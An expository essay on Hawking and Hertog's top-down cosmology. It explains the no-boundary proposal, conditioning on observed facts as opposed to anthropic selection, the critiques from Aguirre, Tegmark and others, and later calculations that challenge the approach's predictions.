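# Hawking's Top-Down Cosmology as an Alternative to Anthropic Selection

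## Hawking's question and the ideas behind his answer

Top-down cosmology is an approach to the origin of the universe that the physicist Stephen Hawking developed from 2002 onwards, mostly with Thomas Hertog. Hawking proposed to take present observations as fixed and compute which past histories, and which further observations, are probable given them. Cosmologists usually work in the other direction, assuming an initial state of the universe and evolving it forward in time. The approach belongs to quantum cosmology, which applies quantum theory to the universe as a whole, and is a rival to anthropic selection, which explains features of the universe by the fact that observers exist to see them.

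In his March 2003 lecture *Cosmology from the Top Down*, Hawking began with what he called the central question of cosmology: why is the universe the way it is? He wanted to know whether string theory predicts the universe we observe, which is expanding and spatially flat, has three large dimensions of space and small variations in density, and obeys the Standard Model of particle physics. String theory treats elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings and includes gravity. M-theory is the larger theory that physicists expect to contain the several versions of string theory.

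Hawking thought most physicists hoped for a unique prediction, but he did not share that hope. By his count the Standard Model has some forty parameters, and he found it too ugly to be the only possible outcome of a fundamental theory. That is a judgement of taste, and a stronger reason is that M-theory has solutions with many different internal spaces, the tiny extra dimensions whose shape fixes which particles and forces exist. String theory seems to allow a large set of stable or long-lived states, which physicists call the landscape. Carr (2007), in *Universe or Multiverse?*, gives 10^500 as an example of how many such states there could be, each with its own particle physics.

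If the theory does not single out our universe, perhaps an outside agency, which Hawking code-named God, chose its initial state. Hawking did not disprove this idea, but he did not think it explained anything. He also thought there was no natural candidate in physics for a special initial state, because the obvious choice, empty flat space, would stay empty and flat.

The remaining option is anthropic selection, which restricts a theory's possible universes to those that contain observers before comparing its predictions with what we see. Steven Weinberg applied the idea to the cosmological constant Λ, which drives accelerating expansion, by pointing out that galaxies could not form if Λ were much larger than its observed value. Carr explains that the most natural value is about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the observed one. In a landscape where Λ varies, Weinberg's bound explains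 why observers find such an implausibly small value.

Hawking's objection to anthropic selection was narrower than his objection to uniqueness. He accepted that the parameters we measure must permit life, and he ended the lecture by placing us at an "anthropically permitted location" in the landscape. But he wanted a selection principle that made no reference to life and relied instead on facts we have already measured, such as the number of large dimensions.

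### The laboratory and the universe

In the bottom-up approach, a physicist studying a particle collision prepares the initial state, uses the Schrödinger equation to calculate how it evolves, and compares the result with what comes out. Hawking and Hertog (2006) argued in *Populating the Landscape* that this approach has predictive power because experimenters control the initial state and can repeat the trial often enough to gather statistics.

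Cosmologists cannot prepare the universe's initial state or repeat the experiment, because they have only one universe to observe. They are also inside the system they study. As Hawking and Hertog put it, "we live in the middle of this particular experiment". A bottom-up cosmologist therefore has to assume an initial state, and cannot explain any present feature that depends on that assumption.

Hawking considered two ways around this. One is inflation, a period of rapid early expansion that would dilute whatever came before it until the beginning hardly mattered. Erasing the beginning completely would take an infinite amount of expansion, which leads to eternal inflation. He thought that scenario was ill-founded and could not be used to predict what a typical observer would see. The other is a universe that existed before the big bang, contracted and then bounced. This only moves the initial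 state into the infinite past, where it must still be specified, because "a boundary condition is a boundary condition". If the universe settled into a lowest-energy state, that state would be a default choice, but Hawking argued that it has no such state because it is always expanding or contracting.

Hawking also called the bottom-up approach "basically classical" because it assumes a single, well-defined beginning. This overstates the case, since one can assume a quantum initial state and evolve it forward with the Schrödinger equation, which Hawking includes in his own description of the approach. His better argument is that classical physics cannot describe how the universe began. He and Roger Penrose had shown that any reasonable classical model of the universe has a singularity in its past, where the classical equations break down. Hawking inferred that the origin was a quantum event.

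### Histories, amplitudes and the no-boundary state

Quantum theory gives each possible outcome an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the outcome's probability. Richard Feynman's path integral is a rule for finding amplitudes. Physics World's *From the present to the past* (2006) explains it with the chance that a photon arrives at some point, which one finds by adding up contributions from every path the photon could take there. Each path contributes e^(iS/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and S is the action, a number computed from the whole path. Contributions from paths close to the straight line reinforce one another and the rest largely cancel, so light seems to travel straight.

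In cosmology a history takes the place of the path. A history is one complete possible course of the universe's geometry and matter, and the sum includes histories that violate Einstein's equations. The outcome is a three-dimensional surface, the universe at one moment, with a particular geometry h and particular matter fields φ on it. A path integral of the ordinary kind needs an initial surface as well as this final one. In 1983 James Hartle and Hawking proposed to do without the initial surface. Their no-boundary state sums over smooth geometries whose only boundary is the present surface:

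Ψ(h, φ) ~ ∫ e^(−S_E), taken over all smooth geometries and fields that end on (h, φ) and have no other edge.

The subscript E stands for Euclidean. In a Euclidean geometry, time behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the geometry can close off without an edge, much as the surface of a globe does at the South Pole. Lehners (2026), in *Connected Geometries in Gravitational Path Integrals, and Normalized No-Boundary Probabilities*, describes the simplest case, a universe containing only a cosmological constant Λ. Its radius grows from zero as (1/H) sin(Hτ) in Euclidean time τ, with H = √(Λ/3), and reaches 1/H at the equator of a four-dimensional sphere. From there the universe expands in ordinary time t, with radius (1/H) cosh(Ht). In units where ħ and 8πG equal 1 (G is Newton's constant), the Euclidean hemisphere multiplies the amplitude by e^(12π²/Λ), so a smaller Λ gives a larger amplitude.

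Nobody can compute the full path integral, so Hawking and Hertog relied on saddle points, the solutions of the field equations that dominate it, and treated each as a most probable history. They found it appealing that the same action governs both the dynamical laws and the quantum state. They also insisted that the no-boundary state remains a proposal and must be judged by its predictions.

### Dropping the initial boundary

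Hawking had two objections to giving the universe's path integral an initial surface. The first was that there is no natural state to put there. The second, more ambitious objection was that even if an initial surface existed, what was on it would make no difference.

Hawking's argument begins with the ordinary path integral, which has one boundary surface in the past and one in the present. Some of the geometries with those boundaries consist of two disconnected pieces, one bounded by the past surface and the other by the present surface. Such geometries exist in the Euclidean regime, and Hawking interpreted them as the annihilation of one universe and the creation of another. Nobody disputes that they can be written down, but it is an assumption that the quantum sum has to include them, since physicists have no complete theory of gravity to determine which geometries belong in it.

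A conserved quantity could block the process, because it would have to pass unaltered from the past surface to the present one, and a disconnected geometry would provide no path between them. Hawking answered that cosmologists had stopped believing in such quantities. They thought that even baryon number, the surplus of matter particles like protons over their antiparticles, had arisen through processes in the early universe. He described this as a trend in the field, which does not prove that no such quantities exist.

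Next he claimed that the disconnected geometries dominate the sum, "because there are so many different possible universes". He gave no calculation to support this in the lecture or in the 2006 paper. A calculation is needed because the terms in a path integral differ in size and can cancel, so the number of disconnected geometries is weak evidence that they dominate.

Grant him all this, however, and the conclusion follows by simple algebra. A geometry in two unconnected pieces contributes a product:

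amplitude(past → present) ≈ amplitude(past → nothing) × amplitude(nothing → present).

A different past state changes only the left-hand factor, which multiplies the amplitude for every possible present equally, so the relative probabilities of different presents don't change. The right-hand factor is a sum over geometries whose only boundary is the present surface, which is the no-boundary amplitude.

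If the argument works, it provides a quantum state, but it does not by itself require using present observations as conditions. One could accept the no-boundary state and simply compute the probabilities of all kinds of universe from it. Hawking also conditioned on present observations because, with only the present surface left to specify, the histories in the sum depend on what one specifies there.

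### The texts, 2002 to 2007

Hawking and Hertog already used the labels "top down" and "bottom up" in April 2002, in *Why Does Inflation Start at the Top of the Hill?*, where they argued that in certain models an inflating universe most probably begins at a maximum of its potential energy. Their reason for a single boundary was more modest at that stage. Scattering experiments require a state before and a state after, whereas cosmologists take measurements in a finite region inside spacetime.

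Hawking made the argument from disconnected universes in a lecture the following year, which the *Index of the Davis Cosmic Inflation Meeting Proceedings* (2003) lists among the plenary talks of a conference at Davis, California, on 22–25 March. He gave a talk with the same title in Santa Barbara that October. The written version has some odd spellings, such as "gowsyan" for Gaussian, because he prepared it for his speech synthesiser.

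In February 2006 Hawking and Hertog combined the no-boundary state with the string landscape. They repeated the argument more cautiously, saying that the late state is "likely to be independent" of the initial one, but dropped this qualification a few lines later. They left out the point about conserved quantities.

The lecture was published in 2007 as a chapter of Carr's volume. Carr's preface traces the chapter to a talk at Trinity College, Cambridge, in September 2005, but the text follows the 2003 lecture almost sentence by sentence and takes nothing from the 2006 paper. The claim of independence appears in the chapter without the hedge. The chapter also omits the lecture's opening paragraph, which contained the question about string theory and the three possible answers. As a result, when Hawking returns at the end to the question with which he "began this chapter", the reader has not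 seen it.

Another change affects the physics. In the lecture, Hawking suggests that the universe had an early stage of near-exponential expansion "considerably larger than the Planck scale", the tiny length at which quantum gravity becomes important. In the book, the stage is "considerably longer than the Planck timescale". The lecture's wording is better because Hawking's methods are reliable only if the universe was never as small as the Planck length. He and Hertog had made the same point about its size in 2002.

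### Later calculations

Others have since calculated the sums that Hawking left out, at least in simple models. Cotler and Jensen (2019), in *Emergent unitarity in de Sitter from matrix integrals*, studied a theory of gravity with one dimension of space and one of time, where they could evaluate the path integral term by term. For a universe that starts as one circle and ends as one circle, the leading contribution does come from two disconnected pieces, a past universe that disappears and a future one that appears. This contribution is of order e^(2S₀), where S₀ is a large number, while the connected geometry contributes at order 1. Disconnected geometries therefore dominate in this model, but because of their weight rather than the variety of possible universes.

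Cotler and Jensen did not draw Hawking's conclusion. In their model the no-boundary state has no finite norm, so no rescaling makes its probabilities add up to one, and they removed it from the evolution. To leading order, the remaining evolution eliminates some initial states and carries the others into the future unchanged, which means that the initial state still matters.

Lehners raises a more damaging difficulty, in four dimensions. The universe can get from its present state to its slightly larger state a moment later by expanding a little. It can also shrink to nothing while another universe appears from nothing and grows to the required size. Each half of that second process contributes a factor of e^(12π²/Λ), whereas ordinary expansion brings no enhancement. By the rule Hawking used, the universe should be far more likely to vanish and reappear, with billions of years of evolution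 in between, than to continue expanding.

Lehners concludes that only connected geometries belong in the sum, mainly because no measurement could detect a spacetime unconnected to ours. He also cites a criterion due to Maxim Kontsevich, Graeme Segal and Edward Witten that limits how far a geometry may depart from real numbers. Disconnected geometries violate this criterion once one smooths out the points where they pinch off. With only connected geometries in the sum, ordinary expansion gets a probability close to one, and the no-boundary state keeps the probabilities that Hartle and Hawking originally assigned to it.

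He was responding to a paper of February 2026 in which Abdalla, Antonini, Bousso and colleagues kept the disconnected geometries. They found that the no-boundary state then gives every possible final universe a normalised probability of almost exactly one, and so predicts nothing. Together, the two results are a problem for Hawking's argument. If disconnected geometries count, they may well make the present independent of the past, but they also leave the no-boundary state without predictions. If they do not count, the state keeps its predictions, but this argument for it fails.

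## Conditioning on what is observed instead of on the existence of observers

The tool for holding present facts fixed is ordinary conditional probability, which Hawking and Hertog wrote in 2006 as

p(α | β, H, Ψ) = p(α, β | H, Ψ) / p(β | H, Ψ).

Here α is the possibility whose probability we want, for example that space is flat, and β is the set of facts we hold fixed. Ψ is the quantum state of the universe, which they took to be the no-boundary state. H is the Hamiltonian, which encodes the dynamical laws. The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the theory's probability for α and β together, and the denominator is its probability for β alone. Dividing them discards every history without β and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to one.

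Hartle (2004), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology*, had already used this formula to explain why a final theory would predict so little by itself. His colleague Murray Gell-Mann once asked him, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why aren't you rich?" Hartle answered that laws simple enough for us to discover probably do not contain most of the world's detail. From H and Ψ alone, the probability that the stock market rises tomorrow is likely to be about one half, and even the time of sunrise cannot be predicted. Adding a few earlier positions and orientations of the Earth to β makes the time of sunrise predictable with high probability.

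Anthropic selection uses the same formula with a particular choice of β. Hawking and Hertog wrote O for a set of conditions that complex life requires, which gives p(α | O, H, Ψ). According to Hartle, the existence of observers helps to explain a value only when adding O turns a broad distribution into a sharply peaked one. If the theory already concentrates its probability on one value, O is unnecessary. If the probabilities are spread out both with and without O, one might as well measure the value and add it to β, an idea Hartle credited to Hawking and Hertog.

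### Three large dimensions

Hawking's main example of a fact to put into β was the number of large dimensions of space. Many physicists hoped to find a mechanism that curls up all the dimensions of string theory except the three we see, but Hawking said in his 2003 lecture that he did not think there was one. The no-boundary proposal gives an amplitude for every number of large spatial dimensions from zero to ten. He considered the relative sizes of these amplitudes irrelevant because we have already measured three large dimensions. We need only the histories that end with three, provided their amplitude is not exactly zero.

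Hawking applied the same reasoning to the internal space that produces the Standard Model. He said that asking how probable this space was compared with its competitors "would be like asking for the amplitude that I am Chinese", when he knew he was British even though there are more Chinese people.

An invented example shows how this differs from anthropic selection. Suppose that theory A allows just four classes of history:

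| Large dimensions of space | Life | Shape of space | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | No | Any | 0.900 |
| Ten | Yes | Any | 0.090 |
| Three | Yes | Flat | 0.006 |
| Three | Yes | Curved | 0.004 |

With no conditions, the probability of three dimensions is 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010, or 1%. The classes with life add up to 0.100, so the probability of three dimensions given life is 0.010/0.100, or 10%. Anthropic selection raises the probability tenfold, but ten dimensions is still more probable. A top-down calculation includes three dimensions in β and calculates the probability of another feature, such as flatness. Given three dimensions, the probability that space is flat is 0.006/0.010, or 60%.

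Hawking thought there were good reasons to believe that life needs three large dimensions of space, but his argument did not rely on them. In theory A, life is nine times more probable in ten dimensions than in three, but this does not change the 60% figure for flatness.

Hawking looked for predictions among quantities that vary continuously. Conditioning on three dimensions and a particular internal space leaves many geometries that differ only by small ripples. All of them satisfy the conditions, so their relative probabilities depend on the quantum state. The ripples appear as slight temperature differences in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Astronomers can compare these differences across many patches of sky, but they can observe only one number of dimensions.

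However, Hawking expected the theory to predict only some features of continuous quantities. He expected it to predict that the ripples have nearly the same strength at every scale, but not how strong they are. He also expected it to predict the total energy density of the universe, but not how this divides between matter and dark energy. He thought constants of nature such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, could take any value compatible with life. The theory would predict only that these constants vary slightly from place to place, and observers could look for this variation.

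### From anthropic principle to selection principle and back

Hawking described the relation between his approach and anthropic reasoning in three ways. In 2002 he and Hertog called the top-down approach "a mathematical formulation of the weak anthropic principle", the principle that we can observe only what is compatible with our presence. A year later Hawking spoke of a "selection principle, rather than the anthropic principle". In 2006 he and Hertog again allowed anthropic reasoning, as one possible choice of β. They claimed that their framework was more general and more predictive than conventional anthropic reasoning.

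The claim to generality is sound because β can contain any fact, including facts irrelevant to life. Hawking and Hertog were thinking of quantum accidents in the early universe whose results then became frozen in. They argued that multiplying a probability by the number of galaxies or observers, as anthropic calculations often do, cannot account for such accidents, because the accidents change the whole history.

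The claim that top-down cosmology is more predictive than anthropic selection is based on its use of the no-boundary proposal rather than on conditioning on measured facts. Anthropic calculations usually assume that the probabilities before selection do not depend on the universe's quantum state. Hawking and Hertog used the proposal to specify a state, and expected this to produce more sharply peaked probabilities. Someone who preferred to condition on observers could adopt the same state and gain the same advantage.

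Top-down cosmology therefore still involves selection, but it does not treat the existence of observers as the privileged condition. The biographical memoir *Stephen William Hawking* (2020) similarly says that quantum cosmology with the no-boundary proposal implies a form of anthropic reasoning without a separate anthropic principle. The two approaches also differ in what they try to explain. Weinberg used the existence of galaxies to try to explain why Λ is small, whereas Hawking did not try to explain why space has three large dimensions. He and Hertog allowed that anthropic reasoning might explain this if conditioning on life always made three dimensions overwhelmingly probable, but in theory A it does not.

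### How much to condition on

Two years before Hawking and Hertog's paper, Aguirre and Tegmark arranged the possible choices of β along a spectrum in *Multiple universes, cosmic coincidences, and other dark matters*. The approach they called bottom-up is at one end and judges a theory by its probabilities before any selection. (Hawking used the same term for evolving the universe forward from an initial state.) Top-down reasoning is at the other end and conditions on everything anyone has measured. Anthropic reasoning falls in between because it conditions only on the existence of observers.

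They used dark matter to show that the choice affects what experimenters should expect to find. Suppose there are several unrelated kinds of dark matter, and that the density of each varies enormously from one universe to another. Bottom-up reasoning suggests that one kind dominates, since unrelated densities rarely come out at the same order of magnitude. Top-down reasoning holds the total at its observed value, about five times the density of ordinary matter. Consider the kinds that tend to be more abundant than this, and let the probability of density ηᵢ rise as ηᵢ to the power nᵢ near the observed value. The most probable mixture then gives kind i the share

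ηᵢ / η_total = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

Two kinds of dark matter with equal powers each make up half, so top-down reasoning predicts several kinds in comparable amounts. Anthropic reasoning predicts the same if observers become rarer as the dark matter density rises above its observed value. If observers become more common instead, it predicts that one kind dominates. Azhar (2015) pointed out in *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* that the top-down prediction also assumes we see something close to the most probable mixture, and that one kind dominates in sufficiently improbable mixtures.

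On this spectrum Hawking's approach is only partly top-down, since he conditioned on a few large-scale facts and left the others to be predicted. Aguirre and Tegmark cited his lecture and the 2002 paper as examples of partial conditioning, and asked "why keep some conditions, and not all, or none?" Hawking's practical answer was to condition on the discrete features that he thought no theory would single out. But this is a judgement about what future theories can do, and someone who hoped to derive the number of dimensions would not condition on it.

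### What conditioning gives up

Aguirre and Tegmark's main worry was that top-down reasoning can protect bad theories from rejection. Suppose a theory gives one result a 99.99999% probability, and a single measurement produces the other. Most scientists would be reluctant to accept the theory. Under top-down reasoning, the unlikely result becomes part of β, so it does not count against the theory when the next prediction is tested. Physicists do condition on improbable arrangements in the laboratory, but there they know that an experimenter set up the apparatus, whereas the universe as a whole has no such wider context.

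In *On making predictions in a multiverse*, a chapter in the same 2007 volume as Hawking's, Aguirre illustrated a related danger. If only an impossible result could count against a theory, 10,000 heads in a row would be no reason to doubt that a coin is fair. Hawking applied the same standard to the number of dimensions when he required only that the amplitude for three not be exactly zero. But he expected the theory to face ordinary tests on the microwave background.

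Aguirre also objected that conditioning on every observation means giving up on explaining any of them. Hawking largely accepted this consequence, admitting that his conclusions would disappoint anyone who hoped the ultimate theory would predict everyday physics. But it weakens his answer to his own central question, why the universe is the way it is, because the approach doesn't explain the features in β.

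Aguirre also objected that the verdict on a theory can depend on when a physicist does the calculation. He imagined a theory that makes it very probable that Λ is much higher than we observe and that the dark matter particle has a mass above 1,000 GeV, roughly a thousand times the mass of a proton. A physicist who already knows Λ puts its low value into β. When an experiment then finds a mass of 1 GeV, she rejects the theory. If she had done the calculation in 1997, before astronomers measured Λ, she would have rejected the theory as soon as they measured it. But a colleague who invents the same theory a week after the dark matter experiment will put both values into β and find no conflict. The evidence is the same in each case, so a sound method should not give different verdicts.

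His remaining objection was that conditioning still requires a measure, a rule for weighting the universes that match the data. Counting each universe once, weighting it by volume, and weighting it by its number of protons and neutrons may give different answers. This is less of a problem for Hawking than for advocates of eternal inflation, because the no-boundary state assigns a probability to each history. These probabilities do not fully solve the problem, since a single history may be large enough to contain many copies of the same data.

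Aguirre was criticising a general method and did not discuss Hawking's lecture. He cited only one work by Hawking, the 2002 paper with Hertog, as an example of a strategy of starting with all observations and gradually conditioning on fewer. He doubted that this would help, because one either ends up conditioning on almost nothing, which makes the exercise a waste of time, or keeps some conditions and still has to justify them.

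### Whether three dimensions can count as evidence

Hawking and Hertog defended their treatment of dimensions with the stronger claim that observing three dimensions "does not help to prove or disprove the theory" unless the amplitude for three dimensions is zero. They reasoned that we have only one universe, and a single observation cannot show whether three dimensions were likely or a lucky chance.

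The claim fails once there is a rival theory. Suppose theory A gives three large dimensions a probability of 1%, while theory B gives them 90%, and both give flatness a probability of 60% given three dimensions. Observing three dimensions then favours B over A by 90 to 1. If the two theories were equally plausible beforehand, A's probability falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%. Including three dimensions in β before the comparison discards this evidence, and the theories appear tied because both give flatness the same 60%.

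Conditioning on what is observed is the standard rule for weighing theories, and Hartle and Srednicki (2007) applied it to cosmology in *Are We Typical?*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory T after seeing data D is proportional to P(D | T) × P(T), where P(T) is the probability assigned to T before seeing the data. Hartle and Srednicki insisted on using all the data when comparing theories, except data that demonstrably don't affect the result.

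Hawking and Hertog were right that one observation cannot reveal a whole probability distribution. A low probability does not by itself refute a theory, because every sufficiently detailed outcome is improbable. But one observation can favour one theory over another. Hawking reasoned this way in the lecture when he noted that the measured parameters seem to lie well inside the range that permits life, and took this to suggest a fairly flat distribution. He contrasted this with his earlier model with Neil Turok, in which the universe would have had only the minimum density needed to form a single galaxy.

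Hawking's comparison with being British is persuasive because British and Chinese people live in the same world, so a larger Chinese population does not make a British Hawking any less likely to exist. But the number of large dimensions applies to the whole universe, and nobody in a history with ten finds three. If all the histories are real, three dimensions is certain to occur somewhere, but so is every possible result of a laboratory experiment, and physicists still use the results they get to test quantum theory's probabilities.

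Hawking and Hertog did not calculate how probable three dimensions are under the no-boundary proposal, so it is unknown how strongly observing them counts for or against the proposal. If every serious rival gave three dimensions the same probability as the proposal does, including them in β would discard no evidence for choosing between the theories.

### Predicting and weighing

Much of the dispute comes from using one number for two purposes. The probability that theory T gives to everything we see is a product:

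p(α, β | T) = p(β | T) × p(α | β, T).

To predict the next observation α from a given theory, one should use all relevant known facts, so the second factor is the right one. Hartle's sunrise and the 60% for flatness are both examples. To decide between theories, one needs the whole product, including p(β | T), which top-down reasoning sets aside. Using the whole product also removes Aguirre's problem with timing, because the joint probability of a low Λ and a light dark matter particle does not depend on which one physicists measure first or when someone thinks of the theory.

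Anthropic explanations often also address what we might have observed if we did not already know the answer. Hartle and Srednicki discussed this question for the temperature of the microwave background, which is about 3 degrees above absolute zero. To answer it, one must decide which facts could have been different and which belong to the definition of "us". If the temperature is part of the definition, we could never have observed anything else. If "us" means any object under 200 kilograms, the question includes the temperature of the radiation that a rock might have received. Most physicists would choose a less extreme definition, but the answer would still depend on which one they chose.

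### The replies

Hawking and Hertog answered Aguirre and Tegmark in a one-sentence footnote in 2006, saying they believed their framework addressed the concerns about a top-down approach but not explaining how. The no-boundary state meets the demand for a measure over histories, and observers can test the theory against its predicted pattern of ripples. Hawking and Hertog's only response in the paper to the worry that the approach could protect bad theories is the argument that the three dimensions of space cannot count as evidence.

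In *Anthropic Bounds on Λ from the No-Boundary Quantum State*, Hartle and Hertog (2013) proposed testing a theory by searching all our data for correlations that it predicts with significant probability and that are sensitive to its details. They did not list correlations that a successful theory must predict, and they rejected the idea that the fundamental laws must make human observers probable. They treated anthropic selection as one of a series of selections, which also included conditions unrelated to life.

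One such condition was the present age of the universe. When they left it out of a calculation of Λ and the size of the early density variations, the theory favoured values that we do not observe. They did not regard this as a failure, because the calculation had ignored a known fact that affects the result. But they deliberately kept the measured values of Λ and the density variations out of the conditions, to test the theory against those values. This partly answers Aguirre's objection, since known values can count as evidence again.

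It does not fully answer the objection. Hartle and Hertog expected a theory to predict only some correlations with significant probability, and treated the others as uninformative rather than as failures. Someone looking for theory A's successes would overlook the 1% probability it gives to three dimensions, even though that low probability puts it behind theory B. Researchers who can choose among many correlations may also find a few that fit their theory by chance. To guard against this, they would have to compare rival theories on the same data, including the data that each theory makes improbable.

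## Computing which histories lead to a universe like ours

A conditional probability is defined only if the theory gives the conditions a nonzero probability. Hawking and Hertog therefore had to find a history that has no boundary in the past and ends in a large, expanding universe with galaxies. In the 2003 lecture, Hawking said he had no definitive answer, but he suggested an early period of inflation. The past of an inflating universe can close off smoothly as half of a four-dimensional sphere, which would leave it without a boundary.

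Hawking and Hertog worked this out in 2006 for a model with a single scalar field φ, a quantity with one value at each point of space. The field drives inflation while its potential energy V(φ) is high and nearly constant, and inflation ends when the field rolls down. They gave the potential two valleys with a broad, flat-topped hill between them. V equals V₀ at the top of the hill, where φ = 0, and equals today's small cosmological constant Λ at the valley floor.

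They then set conditions on a closed three-dimensional surface. They placed it during inflation, since classical laws can describe how the universe evolves from then to the present. The conditions were a high expansion rate and a nearly uniform field close to the top of the hill. The field had to be far enough from the valley for inflation to leave today's universe approximately flat.

Without these conditions, the most probable universe is an empty one. If the field rests at the minimum of its potential, the result is de Sitter space, an expanding universe that contains nothing but a cosmological constant. Its amplitude is about e^(12π²/Λ), which is enormous because Λ is tiny. But it never forms galaxies, so the conditions exclude it. Hawking and Hertog also considered a hot big bang that arises directly as a fluctuation of empty de Sitter space, and judged its amplitude much smaller than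 that of the inflationary histories.

### Starting at the top or lower down

Two saddle points meet the conditions. In the Hawking–Moss solution, the field stays at the top of the hill throughout the Euclidean region. The universe then inflates for a long time, until a quantum fluctuation dislodges the field and it rolls down to the required value. The other solution is a deformed four-sphere, part of a Hawking–Turok instanton. The field starts lower on the slope and climbs towards the required value within the Euclidean region. This universe inflates for less time and is only approximately flat today.

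To compare the Hawking–Moss solution with the deformed sphere, Hawking and Hertog calculated the Euclidean action of each, since a lower action means a higher probability. For a purely Euclidean universe, the deformed sphere had the lower action, which made the top of the hill the least likely starting point. But our universe expands in ordinary time, so its expansion rate is imaginary in the Euclidean formulas. When they substituted imaginary values, the real part of the Hawking–Moss action stayed at −12π²/V₀ while that of the deformed sphere rose above it, so the top of the hill became the most likely starting point.

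Their physical explanation was that a field at the top has more potential energy but, because it is constant, avoids the energy of varying from place to place. On a sufficiently flat hill, the energy avoided is greater than the extra potential energy. Hawking and Hertog had reached the same conclusion in 2002 using the potential V = A(1 − Cφ²/2)², where A is the height of the hill and C measures how sharply it curves. They required C to be below 2/3, which rules out another kind of solution in which the field tunnels through the hill, and plotted the result for C = 1/3.

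### The claimed predictions

Hawking and Hertog used the Hawking–Moss solution to predict a long period of inflation and a perfectly flat universe today. The exact flatness was a real prediction, because the conditions required only approximate flatness. Predicting long inflation was less of an achievement, because the conditions had already put the field near the top of the hill and guaranteed a fair amount of inflation. The calculation only had to determine whether the field was at the top or somewhat below it.

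They also expected to compute the pattern of early fluctuations. The Euclidean region has no edge, so each fluctuation must be smooth there, which fixes its quantum state. Continuing the solution to ordinary time then gives the spectrum of density variations and gravitational waves. Different saddle points leave slightly different spectra, so observers could in principle distinguish between the saddle points.

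The last prediction concerned the landscape, where the potential depends on many fields and has many hills and valleys. Hawking and Hertog argued that a universe like ours can start only at a broad summit or pass that has a single way down and is high enough to produce the density variations from which galaxies grow. Few places qualify, because the fields have to change by about a Planck unit, a very large amount, across such a broad top. Since the universe rolls from there into a neighbouring valley, only a few of the landscape's many states would have a significant amplitude.

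Hawking's 2003 prediction that the fine-structure constant varies across space depends on similar physics. In string theory, this constant is determined by the size and shape of the internal space, which behave like scalar fields. Inflation would stretch their quantum fluctuations across the sky, as it does with the ripples in the microwave background. Astronomers can look for variation in the constant by comparing absorption lines in the light of distant quasars with the same lines in the laboratory. The most precise measurements of individual quasars show no difference in the constant to within a few parts per million. The prediction is a weak test because Hawking expected the size of the variation to depend on parameters the theory could not predict. A detection would support it, but no null result could rule it out.

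### Clunan's correction

A more careful calculation contradicted the claim that the universe starts at the top of the hill. Clunan (2007), working within the top-down framework in Hawking's department at Cambridge, repeated the comparison in *The No-Boundary Probability for the Universe starting at the top*. He thanked Hawking for prompting his interest in the problem.

Clunan considered a universe that starts a small distance ε from the top. To first order in ε, only the field changes. The geometry changes at order ε², but the action also changes at that order, so the change in geometry affects the answer. Hawking and Hertog had not consistently included this change in 2002. Clunan included it, then solved the full equations numerically for C = 1/2, 1/3 and 1/16. In all three cases, the deformed sphere had the lower action for every expansion rate that both solutions allow. A universe that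 starts slightly below the top is therefore more probable than one that starts at the top.

His calculation covers only the region near the summit, so it does not show where the universe starts instead. But it undermines the 2006 predictions, which assumed that the Hawking–Moss solution dominates. Without that assumption, the model no longer predicts perfect flatness, and the argument that only a few landscape states matter loses its premise. The method for computing fluctuations still works, but one has to apply it to a different saddle point.

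### Why the weighting favours little inflation

Clunan's result fits the general formula for no-boundary probabilities. Hartle and Hertog wrote it in 2013 as

probability ∝ exp[3π / (Λ + V(φ₀))],

where φ₀ is the value of the field at the start. Maldacena (2024), in *Comments on the no boundary wavefunction and slow roll inflation*, gives the exponent as 24π²/V in units where 8πG = 1. This is the square of the amplitude e^(12π²/Λ) for empty space, with V in place of Λ. The smaller the initial potential energy, the larger the probability. But a field that starts low on the slope has only a short way to roll, so inflation ends quickly.

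The traditional formula strongly favors universes with little inflation. Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which expands the universe by a factor of about 2.7, and explaining the flatness we observe takes roughly 60. In *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal*, Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a simple potential, V = m²φ²/2, with m chosen to give density variations of the observed size. They found that a universe with more than 60 e-folds was about e^(−10¹²) times as probable as one with only a few, and e^(−10¹²³) times as probable as empty de Sitter space.

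Hawking and Hertog could answer the problem posed by the second number because their conditions exclude empty universes. Maldacena's version of the problem is harder to avoid because he also excludes them, considering only universes in which inflation ends and an ordinary hot big bang follows. He asks how curved space should be in these universes. Each additional e-fold makes space flatter but multiplies the probability by about e^(−10⁹). The exponent comes from the measured strength of the density variations, so it does not depend on a guess about the potential.

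Observations limit the magnitude of the curvature parameter Ω_k, which is zero for flat space, to about 0.003. Maldacena points out that a value of 0.1 would hardly have changed the present universe, so anthropic selection does not explain why the observed value is smaller. During inflation, Ω_k falls as the inverse square of the universe's size, so going from 0.1 to 0.003 takes about 1.75 more e-folds. By his formula, these extra e-folds multiply the probability by roughly e^(−1.75 × 10⁹).

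A top-down cosmologist could add the measured flatness to the conditions, but the theory would then predict that the curvature lies just below the current limit. Each more precise measurement that found no curvature would contradict that prediction, and the cosmologist would have to tighten the condition again. Aguirre and Tegmark saw this danger in top-down reasoning, and here it affects a continuous quantity, the kind that Hawking expected his theory to predict.

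The failure is puzzling because the no-boundary state agrees well with observation for local curvature fluctuations, which Maldacena treats as the same type of quantity as the overall curvature of space. He regards the proposal as elegant and natural, and finds it "unsettling" that it gives the wrong answer for the overall curvature.

### The case against eternal inflation

One way to get more inflation is to let it continue forever in some places. The usual argument starts with a region where the field is nearly uniform. Quantum fluctuations raise the field in about half of the region and lower it in the other half. The half with the higher field has more energy and expands faster, so it soon takes up most of the volume. The average field therefore climbs, and inflation always continues somewhere.

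Hawking raised three objections in the 2003 lecture:

- The result depends on how one divides spacetime into moments. The average field rises if each moment contains points of equal age, but not if it contains points that have expanded by the same amount.
- The equation that links the expansion rate to the energy density expresses a conserved quantity, so he argued that neither side can fluctuate.
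- In four dimensions, eternal inflation would have to be de Sitter space with bubbles in it. The fluctuations of a single field carry too little energy to sustain such a space, except perhaps near the Planck scale, where the calculation fails anyway.

The dependence on time slicing is a serious problem for any claim about volume averages, but it does not show that inflation ends everywhere. The conservation argument seems too strong, because the expansion rate and the energy density change together as the field rolls. The energy argument applies to a single rolling field, so it does not rule out the other form of eternal inflation, in which bubbles keep forming inside a long-lived high-energy state.

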